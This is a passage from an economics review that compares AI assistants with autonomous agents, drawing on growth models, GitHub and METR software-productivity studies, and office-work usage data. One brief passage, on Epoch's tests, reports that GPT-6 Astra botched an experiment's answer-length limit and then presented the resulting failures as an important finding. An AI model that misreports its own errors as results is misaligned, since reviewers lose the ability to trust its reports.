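This result is the same whether AI assists or automates, because the formula depends only on how much cheaper each piece of work becomes. But the effect on GDP differs. With the paper's equations and middle-scenario values, GDP in 2030 is about 5% higher than without AI if all AI use assists people, and about 10% higher if all of it automates. Assistance thus provides about half the gain from automation, compared with the 1% in Sytsma's averages.

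Automation raises GDP more than assistance does because it moves work from people, whose number is fixed, to machines, which companies can build more of. The additional output is mainly the return on the extra investment in machines. Someone has to pay for those machines, so the GDP figures overstate how much better off automation makes people. Automation also changes who receives the income. On the same assumptions, and leaving unemployment aside, the average wage rises by about 4% if AI is used only to assist people and by less than 1% if it is used only to automate work.

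These results assume that AI saves as much on a task when it assists as when it automates. Agents might save more because they need less human time, or they might save less if they make more mistakes. The model also stops at 2030 and leaves out most of the feedback between research and better AI. Even in its most extreme scenario, faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6%, so Korinek and colleagues cannot show what agents might add over decades.

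Their method follows that of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who in 2024 made one of the lowest estimates, that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. According to Jones and Tonetti, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices of data and arrived at 0.7 points. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) surveys such estimates, some of which are above 1 point.

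Sytsma notes that the tool economy's extra growth of 0.2 points is close to Acemoglu's estimate. This only weakly supports the RAND result, because the two figures measure different things. Acemoglu adds up cost savings on existing tasks, while the tool economy's extra growth comes entirely from research. If both estimates were right, the benefit of tools would be closer to their sum. Acemoglu's method also does not depend on whether a person remains involved, so his estimate is not a limit on what tools can do.

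### Agents that cannot replace everyone

The agent economy's extreme results depend on the assumption that agents can perfectly replace workers. If an agent can do any worker's job, more agents always mean more output. Cunningham (2026) considers 100 million human-equivalent AI workers whose number doubles every year. Under a standard growth formula, GDP would soon roughly double every year too. Cunningham presents this as a crazy implication of putting such AI into ordinary models. Sytsma accepts that if production needs both people and agents, the human workforce would also hold back growth in the agent economy.

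Jones and Tonetti build their model on that kind of dependence, setting the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. If machines could do unlimited work on tasks that account for a third of GDP, output would rise by only 18%. Doing the same for 95% of tasks would multiply output by about 3.6, close to the average gap between Sytsma's two economies.

They then simulate future growth, with automation speeding up both production and research. In one version, machines improve at the pace seen across American business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always require people.

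For each version, Jones and Tonetti also compare a future in which machines eventually do every task with one in which 3% of tasks always need people. In the slower version, the two futures are indistinguishable for 75 years. In the faster one, growth explodes within about 35 years or not depending on whether machines take over the last 3%. Automating the final tasks could therefore bring a negligible benefit for most of this century or an enormous one within a few decades, depending on how fast machines improve.

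These figures are preliminary and date from March 2026. A July 2026 critique, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, gives the fastest case as 13% growth by 2040, apparently from a later version. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, believing that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume. Their model counts any task done by a machine as automated, including work done by a combine harvester or ordinary software. In the model, growth depends on moving tasks to machines, but much of that may not require autonomous agents.

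### Checking and safety

Sytsma counts all of an agent's output as useful and subtracts nothing for the cost of reviewing it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of human checking limits growth more than the cost of automation does. On this view, adding agents faster than people can check them produces work that only appears valuable and damages the economy. If each person could check ten agents, for example, there could be at most ten useful agents per available person. The gain could still be large, but once the number of useful agents reached that limit, it could grow only as fast as the population grew or checking improved.

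Sytsma also assumes that agents are safe, but the same method can be used to calculate how much danger would cancel their advantage. For the planner who cares least about risk, a 10% chance that agents would wipe out all output from the start would cancel it. For any planner in the study with a risk aversion of 1 or more, even the smallest chance would, because the formula treats zero output as infinitely bad. This is partly a defect of the formula, which can't sensibly weigh a very small risk of total loss. But it also means that the thresholds of 1.2 to 2.8 times GDP are little help in judging how much danger would justify restraint.

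### Who gains from autonomy

Total output can also hide large differences between workers. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) models an economy in which people with different amounts of knowledge try to solve problems. People who don't know enough to solve a problem can ask someone more knowledgeable, but giving help takes time. Firms therefore assign routine work to less knowledgeable people and exceptions to more knowledgeable ones.

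AI in this economy is either non-autonomous, meaning it can only give advice, or autonomous, meaning it can also do the work itself. The least knowledgeable people gain most from non-autonomous AI because it helps them with hard problems without competing for their jobs. It is also cheaper, since it has no other use that would push up its price. The most knowledgeable people gain more from autonomous AI because it does routine work for them, whereas AI that can only advise competes with them in the role where their knowledge is most valuable.

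Autonomous AI produces more in total because it can do everything that non-autonomous AI can and more. The least knowledgeable people lose if it knows only as much as an ordinary worker, since it then competes with them directly, but they gain from its cheap advice if it knows as much as the experts. Ide and Talamàs conclude that governments deciding how much autonomy to allow face a trade-off between output and inequality.

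*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), which models software work, gives another reason why autonomy may favour skilled people. In its model, more skilled developers can check an agent's work with less effort, which makes it easier for them to delegate.

### When autonomy spreads without being better

Autonomous AI may also spread where assistance would produce more overall. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models local service firms that choose between equipping a full team with AI and using AI to replace part of it. Workers spend some of their wages at other local firms, so each firm that replaces staff reduces the others' sales.

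Suppose a full team costs 100, and a firm could save 57 of that by replacing staff with AI. A firm that keeps its team earns an extra 0.2 for each unit of local demand, because people can tailor the service and take responsibility for it. If every firm keeps its staff, local demand is 300 and each team brings in an extra 60, so no firm gains by replacing staff to save 57. If every firm replaces staff, and workers would have spent half their lost wages locally, demand falls by 28.5 to 271.5. A full team would then bring in only an extra 54.3, which is less than the 57 saved, so no firm gains by rehiring.

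The outcome with full teams is better for the local economy. But as AI becomes able to replace more of each team, firms become more likely to replace staff, and beyond a certain point that is the only stable choice. The result depends on firms earning more from each extra customer when people are involved, which will not be true in every industry. It also applies to a local economy, where money paid to distant AI companies and owners largely leaves the area. Still, the model shows that the marginal value of autonomy can be negative for the economy as a whole even when each firm has a good reason to adopt it.

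## Software: what each generation of coding tools added

Growth models rely on assumptions about how much tools and agents add to a worker's output, but in software researchers can measure it. Three generations of AI tools reached programmers within three years, so researchers can compare what each one added to the same kind of work. Programmers also leave dated records on GitHub, which show how much code they wrote and how much of it ended up in a finished product. The main drawback of studying software is that AI has advanced further there than in other occupations.

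GitHub's Copilot brought autocomplete to programmers in June 2022, and by September 2023 both Copilot and its rival Cursor had a chatbot inside the code editor. GitHub launched a synchronous agent, which programmers watch as it works, in late February 2025. It launched an asynchronous agent, which they can leave alone, on 19 May, and OpenAI launched its Codex agent the same month. Programmers therefore had purely assistive tools for more than two and a half years before agents arrived, but asynchronous agents followed synchronous ones after only about three months.

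### Gains from each generation

In the largest comparison, Demirer and colleagues tested their model of production in stages on more than 100,000 developers. They combined public GitHub records with confidential usage data from Microsoft, GitHub's owner, to find out when each developer took up a tool. They then matched each adopter with a developer who had been about as active on the same date one year earlier, and compared how the pair's weekly output changed over the next 30 weeks. Comparing adopters with non-adopters in the same year could mislead, because many apparent non-adopters use AI privately and early adopters may be more productive anyway.

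In weeks 21 to 30, autocomplete users' commits had risen 36% relative to those of matched developers. Synchronous agents raised commits by 109%, and asynchronous agents made commits of their own equal to another 34% of the developer's earlier output. These add up to cumulative gains of about 40%, 140% and 180%.

The gains were much smaller for finished software. The last two columns of this table show the share of the total gain that came from autocomplete alone, and from autocomplete and synchronous agents together.

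| Measure | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents | Total | Autocomplete's share | Share with synchronous agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% | 14% | 60% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% | 18% | 82% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% | 20% | 81% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% | 7% | 52% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% | 26% | 74% |
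| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | 30% | 33% | Unknown |

Autocomplete provided a fifth of the gain in commits and a third of the gain in releases, well under half in both cases. Its share was lowest for pull requests, which asynchronous agents open by themselves.

The answer changes if synchronous agents also count as assistance, as they should when a programmer steers them. Assistance then provided about four fifths of the gain in commits and three quarters of the gain in projects, but only about half of the gain in pull requests. The split for releases is unknown. Demirer and colleagues give no figure for asynchronous agents because these agents cannot publish a release themselves. But many developers in the synchronous sample also used asynchronous agents, which may have contributed to the developers' releases.

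Developers also seem to use the two kinds of agent together. In Microsoft's data, developers who take up an asynchronous agent use synchronous agents about five times as much as before. Few developers use only the asynchronous kind.

### How reliable the shares are

The release figures are the least certain. Most developers publish no releases in a typical three months, which reduces the autocomplete sample from about 14,000 people to 3,500. Given the margin of error, autocomplete's 10% increase in releases could be anywhere from about 2% to 18%, and its share of the total anywhere from a tenth to nearly a half. Among synchronous tools, releases rose by 29% for Claude Code users but hardly at all for users of GitHub's agent or Codex. Claude Code's users may already be more skilled, since most of them run it from a command line.

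The totals assume that the gains can simply be added together. Many people who adopted agents in 2025 must already have had autocomplete or a chatbot, so compounding the agents' gains with autocomplete's may be more accurate. Doing so raises the total gain in commits to about 230% and lowers autocomplete's share from 20% to 16%. The figures for releases barely change.

People may also adopt a tool because they are about to start a burst of work. To see how much this inflates the results, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis for two products without AI. They found no lasting effect for GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and an effect of about 23% for Docker, a software-packaging tool that may itself make people more productive. Subtracting the full 23 points would reduce the gain in commits to 86% for synchronous agents and 13% for autocomplete. The 13% is probably too low, because Cui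 and colleagues found a gain of roughly 26% in field experiments with the same autocomplete tool.

The averages give every developer equal weight, and occasional programmers had the largest percentage gains. Among the most active quarter, who write most of the code and averaged more than 20 commits a week, autocomplete added 21%, synchronous agents 62% and asynchronous agents 7%. Asynchronous agents therefore provided about 8% of this group's total gain, compared with about 26% for the least active quarter.

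Part of the agents' advantage comes from better models rather than autonomy. The autocomplete users of 2022 had a single model throughout the study, while the agents ran on models that were three years newer and still improving. Among the first people to adopt Claude Code, the gain in commits declined and levelled off over the summer of 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November. Demirer and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the model, not to users' growing experience. The study has no group that used a 2025 model only for autocomplete, so it can't separate the value of autonomy from that of a better model.

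### Why so much code led to so few releases

The estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25 comes from the autocomplete results alone, because autocomplete acts directly on only one stage. Demirer and colleagues took the 228% rise in lines of code as given and looked for the parameter values that best reproduced the gains at the five later stages. They assumed that every stage has the same elasticity and relies equally on the stage before it, which is unlikely, and they describe the result as suggestive. The model still fits closely, predicting a 9% rise in releases against a measured 10%.

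With the same values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only a little over 9% if people's effort at the later stages stayed the same. Autocomplete had already provided nearly all of that gain. Synchronous agents raised releases by 20%, more than extra code alone could explain, which suggests that their help with files, commits and pull requests matters more than the extra code.

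The model also gives an estimate of how much more agents could add at the stages they have reached. The three generations together raised pull requests by 148%. According to the model, that should raise releases by about 28%, close to the measured 30%, and even unlimited pull requests would raise them by only about 32%. Larger gains would have to come from the work that follows a pull request, such as combining changes into a working project and preparing a release. This limit would be higher if programmers spent the time they save on those later stages.

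### More apps, but little extra use

Because a release is worth little if nobody uses it, Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four marketplaces. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000 in mid-2026. The number of new Android apps had been falling for years but recovered from 42,000 a month to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed little change.

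Use of the new apps did not grow with their number. In the three marketplaces with usage data, the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps collected in their first three months stayed flat or fell. On the App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

One possible explanation is that the extra apps are poor. Another is that people have limited attention and struggle to find new apps, which no coding tool would fix. Either way, the public seems to have gained little from the extra apps so far. But three months is a short time for an app to find an audience, and the data leave out software that companies write for their own use, which may provide many of the benefits.

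### Agents in projects that already used AI

In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) come close to measuring the marginal value of autonomy. (An IDE is a code editor.) They studied open-source projects that had received at least ten pull requests from agents, and they treated the month of the first one as the month the project adopted agents. Of these projects, 401 had no trace of any AI tool before agents, while another 117 already had settings for an AI editor such as Cursor in their files. They matched the first group with 606 similar projects and the second with 73.

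After adopting agents, the agent-first projects had 36% more monthly commits, but the editor-first projects had only 3% more. Lines of code added rose by 77% in the agent-first projects and fell by 6% in the editor-first projects. The editor-first projects had 16% to 28% more commits in the first three months after adoption, but by the sixth month their commits were about 35% below the expected level.

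The evidence is too thin to conclude that AI editors had already provided almost everything agents had to offer, as these results imply at face value. With only 73 comparison projects, the margin of error on the 3% runs from a fall of about 14% to a rise of about 23%. The editor-first projects had also handled more pull requests, with a median of 740 compared with 122 for the agent-first projects. Large, established projects may gain little from agents whatever tools they used before, because their maintainers have to examine each change carefully.

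It is also unclear how much assistance each group had. The AI editors can run agents themselves, so some editor-first projects may already have been using synchronous agents. For those projects, the 3% would measure what unsupervised agents add to supervised ones. Some programmers on agent-first projects may also have used autocomplete without leaving a trace in the project's files.

Agents also seem to have made code harder to maintain. Agarwal and colleagues found that complexity, a measure of how difficult code is to follow, rose by 35% in agent-first projects and 43% in editor-first projects. Part of the increase in editor-first projects probably has another cause, because their complexity was already unusually high two months before agents arrived. The problem is not specific to autonomous agents, since an earlier study of Cursor by He and colleagues found that complexity rose by 41%.

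In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same projects by whether their files included written instructions for AI tools, such as coding rules. Commits rose by 28% to 38% whether or not a project had such instructions. But in agent-first projects, complexity rose by 53% without instructions and 27% with them. Teams that write instructions for AI are probably more careful in other ways too, so the instructions themselves may not explain the difference.

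### Trials that measured time

Randomised trials avoid the bias that arises when people choose whether to adopt a tool. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes two such trials with experienced open-source developers (METR, 2026). The developers listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects, and the tasks were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%.

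METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. This time AI appeared to cut task time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both margins of error included a 9% slowdown.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One described avoiding tasks that would take AI two hours but a person 20. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. Cutting pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably also discouraged people from taking part. Developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, which made tasks hard to time.

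METR believes AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its own data very weak evidence of how much more. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates speedups of 5% to 25%, depending on the tasks and developers. The upper end uses assumptions deliberately chosen to favour AI, to see how much the tasks missing from the data might matter.

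Suproteem Sarkar studied companies' merged changes (those accepted into a project) after Cursor made its agent the default way of working. Demirer and colleagues put the gain at 35% to 40%. Cursor already offered AI assistance, so this suggests that agents can add much more to assistive tools than the 3% seen in editor-first projects. But a programmer usually watches an agent working inside an editor, so Sarkar's result is better evidence for the value of synchronous agents than for leaving agents to work alone.

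### Why the results differ

| Study | Unit measured | Period | Effect of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Developers' weekly commits | 2025 to early 2026 | 109% more from synchronous agents; a further 34% from asynchronous agents |
| Demirer and colleagues | Developers' weekly releases | 2025 to early 2026 | 20% more from synchronous agents |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Projects' monthly commits | January 2024 to November 2025 | 36% more in agent-first projects; 3% more in editor-first projects |
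| Sarkar | Companies' merged changes | 2025 | 35% to 40% more |
| METR, first trial | Time per task | February to June 2025 | 19% more time |
| METR, second trial | Time per task | From August 2025 | 4% to 18% less time, unreliable |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. METR timed individual tasks, while the GitHub study counted commits per week. A programmer who runs two agents at once, or spends an extra evening coding, makes more commits without finishing any one task faster. If each task takes 18% less time, a programmer can finish about 22% more tasks in the same hours, which is a substantial gain but far less than double the output.

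Developers' gains can also look smaller when measured by project. If adopters make a fifth of a project's commits and double their output, the project's total rises by only 20%. Developers with agents also spread their work over more projects, so each project gets only part of the increase.

The results depend on when each study ran, because the agents improved quickly. METR's first trial ended five months before the release of Opus 4.5, and most of the projects in the study by Agarwal and colleagues had adopted agents by July 2025. The gain for Claude Code users rose from about 140% in weeks 11 to 20 to about 199% in weeks 21 to 30, so a study that ended a few months earlier could have produced a quite different figure.

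The GitHub study probably overstates the benefit for programmers in general, because it covers people who chose to adopt a tool and who may have the most to gain from it. METR's second trial probably understates the benefit, because it lost some of the keenest users and the tasks that suited AI best.

The estimated gain depends most on which output is counted. Agents can write long-winded code, which inflates line counts, and a commit may contain work that nobody ends up using. Merged changes and releases are more meaningful measures, and their rise of 20% to 40% in these studies is a better estimate of what the agents of 2025 added than a doubling of commits. Most of that gain seems to have come from agents working with a person, and there is little evidence so far that letting them work alone added much to finished software.

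### Whether review is still the bottleneck

Agents have improved a great deal since then. The GitHub records in the study by Demirer and colleagues end in March 2026, so they can't show whether the newest agents have made human review less of a constraint. Recent tests of the quality of agents' work give some indirect evidence.

The research organisation Epoch AI tried giving its own work to AI. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes how six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, building interactive data tools and planning research. Each model had about as much background information as a new employee, but only one attempt and no human help. The best two, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards Epoch sets for its staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A person would still have had to check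 and correct the work on every task. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that those two newer models and four others also fell short of the standard for employees.

The score of 65% may overstate how much work the agents saved, since the standards they missed may be the hardest to meet. Checking their work can also be slow. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. To catch the error, a reviewer would have to examine how the experiment worked, not just read the conclusions.

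Agents did better on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, so review may be less of a constraint in software than in research. Hong and colleagues also dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The need for review may therefore disappear one task at a time, long before an agent can do a whole job unchecked.

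Some programmers believe that agents have already come further. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, had early access to GPT-6 Astra and called it one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". It based that judgement on heavy use, not a controlled comparison. Other tests suggest that software isn't the model's strongest area. It scores 164 on an index of software engineering benchmarks, against 167 for Fable 5.1 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, leads a broader benchmark of professional work but does badly on its software tasks (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*).

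Review is probably still a bottleneck in software, though less so for routine changes than for work that requires judgement. None of these tests measured review time, which matters as much as how often agents succeed. If an agent gets nine out of ten changes right, a person still has to review all ten unless automated tests can identify the bad one.

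## Office work: assistants and agents on the same tasks

Office work has no equivalent of a software release to count, so researchers have estimated how long the same task takes with an assistant and with an agent, or measured how much work people hand over to AI. Most of the data come from AI companies studying their own customers, who may use AI more than other people do.

### When an agent is worth briefing

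Giving a task to an agent takes more effort at the start and the end than asking a chatbot a question. The user has to explain what the result should look like, and later has to check it. In between, the agent carries out steps that a chatbot's user would have to do or direct. In *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Jeremy Yang and colleagues write the cost of a task as

*C* = *f* + *m* × *s*

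where *s* is the number of steps, *f* is the fixed cost of briefing and checking, and *m* is the cost of each step. An agent has a higher *f* and a lower *m* than a chatbot, so it is cheaper only for tasks with more steps than

(agent's *f* − chatbot's *f*) ÷ (chatbot's *m* − agent's *m*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot costs $1 to ask and $5 a step, counting the user's time, while an agent costs $16 to brief and check and $2 a step. The agent's fixed cost is $15 higher, but each step costs $3 less, so the two cost the same at five steps. A three-step task costs $16 with the chatbot and $22 with the agent, but a 20-step task costs $101 with the chatbot and $56 with the agent.

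Like the model of chained steps, this one assumes that checking a long task takes no longer than checking a short one. If checking added $1 a step in this example, the threshold would rise to 7.5 steps, and if it added $3 or more a step, the agent would never be cheaper.

### Search and Computer on the same requests

Yang and colleagues then compared two Perplexity products: Search, which answers questions, and Computer, a general-purpose agent. They looked for people who had sent both products nearly identical opening requests between late February and late May 2026. They kept only the Computer sessions in which the agent did more than research, for instance by running code or writing a file, and sampled 10,000 pairs.

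Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for Search. These times measure machine effort rather than benefit, but users seemed happier with Computer's results. They showed clear dissatisfaction, for example by correcting the answer or asking again, after 1.3% of Computer's responses and 2.9% of Search's. This measure misses errors that users didn't notice.

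Users sent more messages when working with the agent, averaging 5.3 in a Computer session compared with 2.8 in a Search session. Computer also paused for the user in 38% of sessions, most often to get approval for an action. Many of these sessions were therefore closer to supervised work than to full automation.

The pairs probably favour the agent. People may have typed the same request into both products because Search's answer was not enough. Yang and colleagues also kept only sessions in which Computer took some action, which selected tasks that a question-answering product could not finish alone.

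### How the time saving depends on assumptions

According to the study, the average task takes 269 minutes for a person who has only Search and 36 minutes with Computer, a saving of 87%. The researchers estimated the 269 minutes without timing anyone. They listed the actions Computer took in each session and assigned each one the minutes a skilled person would need: 15 for writing a new file, 10 for editing one, and 5 for running a command. They counted research as zero minutes because Search already does it. The 36 minutes include 26 minutes of work by the agent and an assumed 10 minutes of human oversight.

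This method assumes that a person would take the same steps as the agent, although a person might need far fewer commands and drafts. As a check, the researchers had a language model estimate how long each task would take a person, using only the text of the request. The estimates averaged 227 minutes. They also interviewed 25 active users, whose accounts implied a typical speedup of about 25 times. Neither check involved timing anyone, and active users are likely to benefit most.

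The finding that Computer is faster is more certain than the size of its advantage. It would still be faster on average unless the estimated minutes per action were about seven times too high or oversight took about four hours. But 10 minutes of oversight is less than two minutes for each message the user sends, including time to read the output. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that reading everything their agents produce would take even the company's non-technical employees half their working week.

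The comparison also gives the person a weak assistant. Search helps with research but not with drafting files or writing code, which many chatbots can do. If a better assistant cut the 269 minutes by two thirds, to about 90, and overseeing the agent took 30 minutes instead of 10, the agent would save 34 minutes per task instead of 233. But a user who does something else while the agent works spends only the oversight time, so the agent could save more human effort than elapsed time.

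The study has no estimate for people working without AI, so it cannot show what share of the total gain comes from assistance. For writing, an earlier experiment by Noy and Zhang (2023) allows a rough estimate. Yang and colleagues report that ChatGPT cut the time 453 professionals took on writing tasks in that experiment by 40%. For writing requests, Yang and colleagues estimate that Computer saves 85% of the time compared with Search. Search's users do the writing themselves, so that baseline is fairly close to writing without AI.

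A piece of writing that takes 100 minutes without AI would then take 60 with the chatbot and 15 with the agent. The chatbot would save 40 minutes, nearly half of the 85 saved with the agent. But if writers used the saved time to write more, output per hour would rise to 1.67 times its old level with the chatbot and 6.67 times with the agent, so the chatbot's gain would be only about an eighth of the agent's. The two studies used different tasks and models three years apart, so these shares are only illustrative.

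### Tasks that people never gave to the assistant

Comparing identical requests misses work that people take on only because they have an agent. To look for such work, Yang and colleagues took one Computer request and one Search request from each of 5,000 users and matched them to a US government catalogue of nearly 19,000 job tasks. In 23% of the Computer requests, they found at least one task that appeared in none of the Search requests. Most of these tasks involved software, documentation or charts.

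Such tasks add value in an economy with agents but not in one with only assistants, so ignoring them overstates the share of the benefit that assistants provide.

But the 23% is probably an overestimate. The 5,000 Search requests covered an average of 2.4 tasks each, or about 12,000 in all, so many of the catalogue's tasks would be missing by chance even if people sometimes used Search for them. When the researchers sorted requests into about 2,000 broader activities, the share with something new fell to 5%. With 332 activities, it was below 1%.

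New tasks also tend to be worth less than the tasks people were already doing. If someone did not think a task was worth 269 minutes with Search, its value is less than 269 minutes of their time. If an agent reduces the human time to 10 minutes, the gain is between 0 and 259 minutes, or about 130 on average if the values are spread evenly over that range. An existing task of the same length saves the full 259 minutes. On these assumptions, new tasks would account for about 13% of what the agent adds, even if 23% of requests were entirely new.

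Tasks that people can do only with an agent would account for much more of the benefit if people had valuable work that they lacked the time or money to do. In a numerical example illustrating Yang and colleagues' model, a user can't afford a ten-step task without an agent, although the task is worth more than it would cost. With an agent, the user can afford both this task and a smaller one, which together provide 174 of the 220 units of extra value.

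People kept using the assistant after they adopted the agent. Compared with similar users who had not tried Computer, those who adopted it went on to make about one more Search request a day. Part of the increase may come from people adopting Computer when they had more work to do.

### How much work people hand to agents

For a broader picture of office work, Johnston and colleagues compared use of OpenAI's Codex agent with use of ChatGPT. The figures cover the 28 days to 11 June 2026 and include only people who used at least one of the two products.

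| Group | Used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individual users | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Users in organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Nearly all | 99.8% |

Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. An agent generates many of them as it plans, writes commands and retries after mistakes, so a few heavy users can account for most of the total. The table implies that the average Codex user in an organisation generated about ten times as many tokens with Codex as the average user there generated with ChatGPT. For individual users, the ratio was at least 20.

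Codex's share is much lower when averaged over users instead of tokens. It generated 88.3% of all the tokens used by engineers in organisations, but 26.8% of the average engineer's tokens. For legal staff, the figures were 17.6% and 1.9%. In June, the typical lawyer with access to these products still used a chatbot for nearly everything.

Token counts measure how much text the models produce, which is a reasonable sign of how much work people are delegating, but they don't measure time saved or whether anyone used the result. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* acknowledges that a short response can be very valuable and a long one may add little. For example, a 300-token chatbot answer that helps a manager avoid a bad contract may be worth more than an agent's 300,000-token report.

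Office workers are taking up agents quickly, though from a low base. OpenAI reports that its business customers' legal departments have 108 times as many weekly Codex users as in February, and their sales departments 41 times as many, compared with five times as many among engineers. *How agents are transforming work* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's own legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex in January 2026, but that it had become their main AI tool by around April. These employees had training and unlimited use of the product, so other companies may take much longer.

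The choice of product also affects how much people delegate, even when the task is similar. Anthropic's Economic Index report of June 2026 finds that a typical chat that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds, while a typical Claude Code session that does so has a single human prompt. Claude Code still worked with more autonomy when the comparison included only sessions with the same class of model. Writers who use a coding agent may be unusually comfortable with delegating, which could explain part of the difference.

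### What assistants had changed in office jobs

In a field experiment by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, workers in ordinary jobs received an AI assistant built into their software for email, meetings and writing. According to Johnston and colleagues, the workers saved a meaningful amount of time, especially on email, but there was little evidence that they did more tasks or different ones.

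Bottlenecks may be one reason, since a worker who finishes an email sooner may still have to wait for a reply or attend the same meetings. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI. Such reorganisation could make assistants as well as agents more valuable, so the small changes in the experiment do not show the most that assistance can do.

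Some evidence suggests that agents can raise office output in a company that has reorganised around them. Wilmers and colleagues report that Anthropic closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts as agents spread through the company. They also followed the same employees over time and found that output rose after people adopted new AI tools. Growing demand for Anthropic's products could explain some of the increase in sales.

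People use chatbots to complete tasks as well as to get advice. Anthropic's Economic Index classifies a conversation as augmentation if the user learns from Claude, works with it on a task or has it check something, and as automation if Claude completes a task with little input. Augmentation made up 53% of conversations on Claude's website in February 2026, up from 52% in November 2025, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Much of the other 47% is also assistance, because automation includes requests such as translating a document, where the user still reads the translation and decides how to use it.

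Automation is more common when companies connect Claude directly to their own software. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that automation made up 77% of such business use. In March 2026 it reported that automation had fallen sharply in this traffic, but the fall may not mean that people had become more involved, because much of the traffic now came from Claude Code, which splits one job into many small requests that Anthropic classifies separately.

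### How far assistance had spread when agents arrived

General-purpose agents began to reach office workers in large numbers in early 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release. By then, many people had used an assistant at work. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of people in a national survey were using generative AI for work in November 2025, but only about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of that year.

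*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which analyses a US Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to January 2026, finds that 18% of firms used AI and that those firms employed 32% of workers. The two numbers differ partly because most firms are small and large firms use AI more. In some firms, employees used AI even though the company had not formally adopted it.

Adoption was also often shallow. Among the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. About two thirds used AI only to augment workers' tasks, and only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced employment.

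Later data show slow growth. By early May 2026, 19.8% of firms used AI, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. The rate was 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software and media, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail. TechInformed, citing the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports just over 21% for the second quarter. Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable because the Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025 from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). The survey also asks about AI in general, so some of these firms may have been using agents.

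Assistants therefore came first in office work, but agents arrived before most firms had adopted assistants. That weakens the argument that firms would have made most of the gains with assistants by then. In the writing example, a company whose staff already use a chatbot would save 45 minutes on each piece by switching to an agent. A company with no AI would save 85 minutes and might credit all of it to autonomy, though a chatbot could have saved nearly half of that time.

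## Driving, medical imaging and customer support compared

Supervising a car takes as long as driving it, whereas a support worker can check a suggested reply in seconds. Radiology is closer to driving, because a radiologist has to look at a scan even if software has already analyzed it. The three sectors also differ in how much harm an error does and who has to pay for it.

### Driver assistance and inattention

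Driver assistance includes emergency systems, which act only when a crash looks likely, and partial automation, which steers and controls speed continuously while the driver watches. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, has found that collision warnings combined with automatic braking cut rear-end crashes by about half. Partial automation makes long journeys more comfortable, but in 2024 the IIHS reported little evidence that it prevents crashes.

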